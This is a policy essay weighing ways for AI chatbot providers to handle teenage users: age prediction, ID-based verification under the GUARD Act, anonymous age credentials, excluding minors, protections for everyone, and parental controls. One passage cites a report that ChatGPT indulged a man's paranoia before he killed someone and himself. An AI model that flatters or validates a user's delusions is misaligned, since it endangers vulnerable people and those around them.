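OpenAI prefers to infer age and use the teen version when in doubt. It says it puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom when these conflict. With this approach, most adults don't have to prove their age, and not every teenager needs an identity document. But the company has to analyse the behaviour of everyone whose age it hasn't verified, and the public still has no current error rates for its system. In an Australian survey that Lueks and colleagues cite, only about 16% of adults were comfortable with tracking online activity to estimate age, compared with 38% for a face scan or voice print.

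Another option is to verify everyone's age before they can use the service. The amended GUARD Act would require this for AI companions, using evidence such as financial records or an age-verified app-store account. Documents are much better evidence of age than conversations, and checking them doesn't require a company to profile anyone's behaviour. However, if 11% of the 900,000 adults in the example had no photo ID, a rule that accepted only photo ID would exclude 99,000 of them, more than the 56,000 the classifier wrongly flags. The bill's wider range of evidence would help some of them, but EFF points out that millions of Americans lack accounts at major banks. According to EFF, an earlier version of the bill had no appeal process for errors in age estimation.

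Better technology can address part of the privacy objection. Lueks and colleagues describe digital credentials that prove someone is over 18 without revealing their name or birth date. With the strongest kind, the issuer can't see where people use the credential, and websites can't use it to track them. Respondents in one Australian study found simple age tokens the most comfortable option. These tools don't help someone who can't get a credential, and an adult can still verify an account and hand it to a child.

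Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to exclude minors until its protections work. Its Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, and Fowler, writing about the institute's tests, called on OpenAI to make the service 18+ in the meantime. When ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky called distinct, age-appropriate experiences for teenagers "the right direction", but the institute worries that parents will trust safeguards that often fail.

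OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues that keeping teenagers away from AI until adulthood would leave them less prepared to use it. It says nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. This figure doesn't show how much they benefit or whether the protections are good enough.

In practice, excluding minors also requires the company to identify them, which ChatGPT failed to do in the institute's own test. If OpenAI announced an 18+ rule without better age checks, honest teenagers would lose the teen version, while those who lied would keep using the adult one. Some of the honest ones would probably start lying. Exclusion is therefore much easier to justify with reliable verification, but then it also has the drawbacks of verification.

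A chatbot provider could avoid estimating age by giving all users the same protections, as Britain's code on children's data allows. This would also protect vulnerable adults. 404 Media mentions a report about a 56-year-old man who killed someone and then himself after ChatGPT indulged his paranoia. Even a perfect age classifier would have left him in the adult version. The objection is that adults would lose access to lawful material they want. OpenAI hopes to avoid this by using age prediction to "treat adults like adults".

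Privacy groups would rather regulate companies' conduct than have them sort users by age. In a guide to age verification laws, EFF (2026) calls for a comprehensive federal privacy law instead, and in its response to the GUARD Act it also calls for targeted enforcement against companies that cause harm. A privacy law could limit what companies collect and infer about everyone, but it wouldn't by itself stop a chatbot from giving a 13-year-old dangerous dieting advice.

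In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) also opposes age verification and blanket bans, and prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and better tools for parents. The evidence for relying on parents is weak. Torney and Radesky say that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. Lueks and colleagues cite an internal Meta study of 1,000 teenagers and their parents, which found that supervision tools had little measurable effect on compulsive social media use. Crisis alerts might work better than time limits, but only for families that have linked their accounts.

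These positions conflict less if a company considers each safeguard separately. Good answers to people in crisis, reminders to take breaks and a ban on the chatbot claiming to have feelings have little downside for adults, so the threshold for them is close to zero and the company can apply them to everyone. Many adults want romantic roleplay and graphic violence in fiction, but these may harm a 13-year-old, so the company has to estimate age, check it or refuse such requests from everyone.
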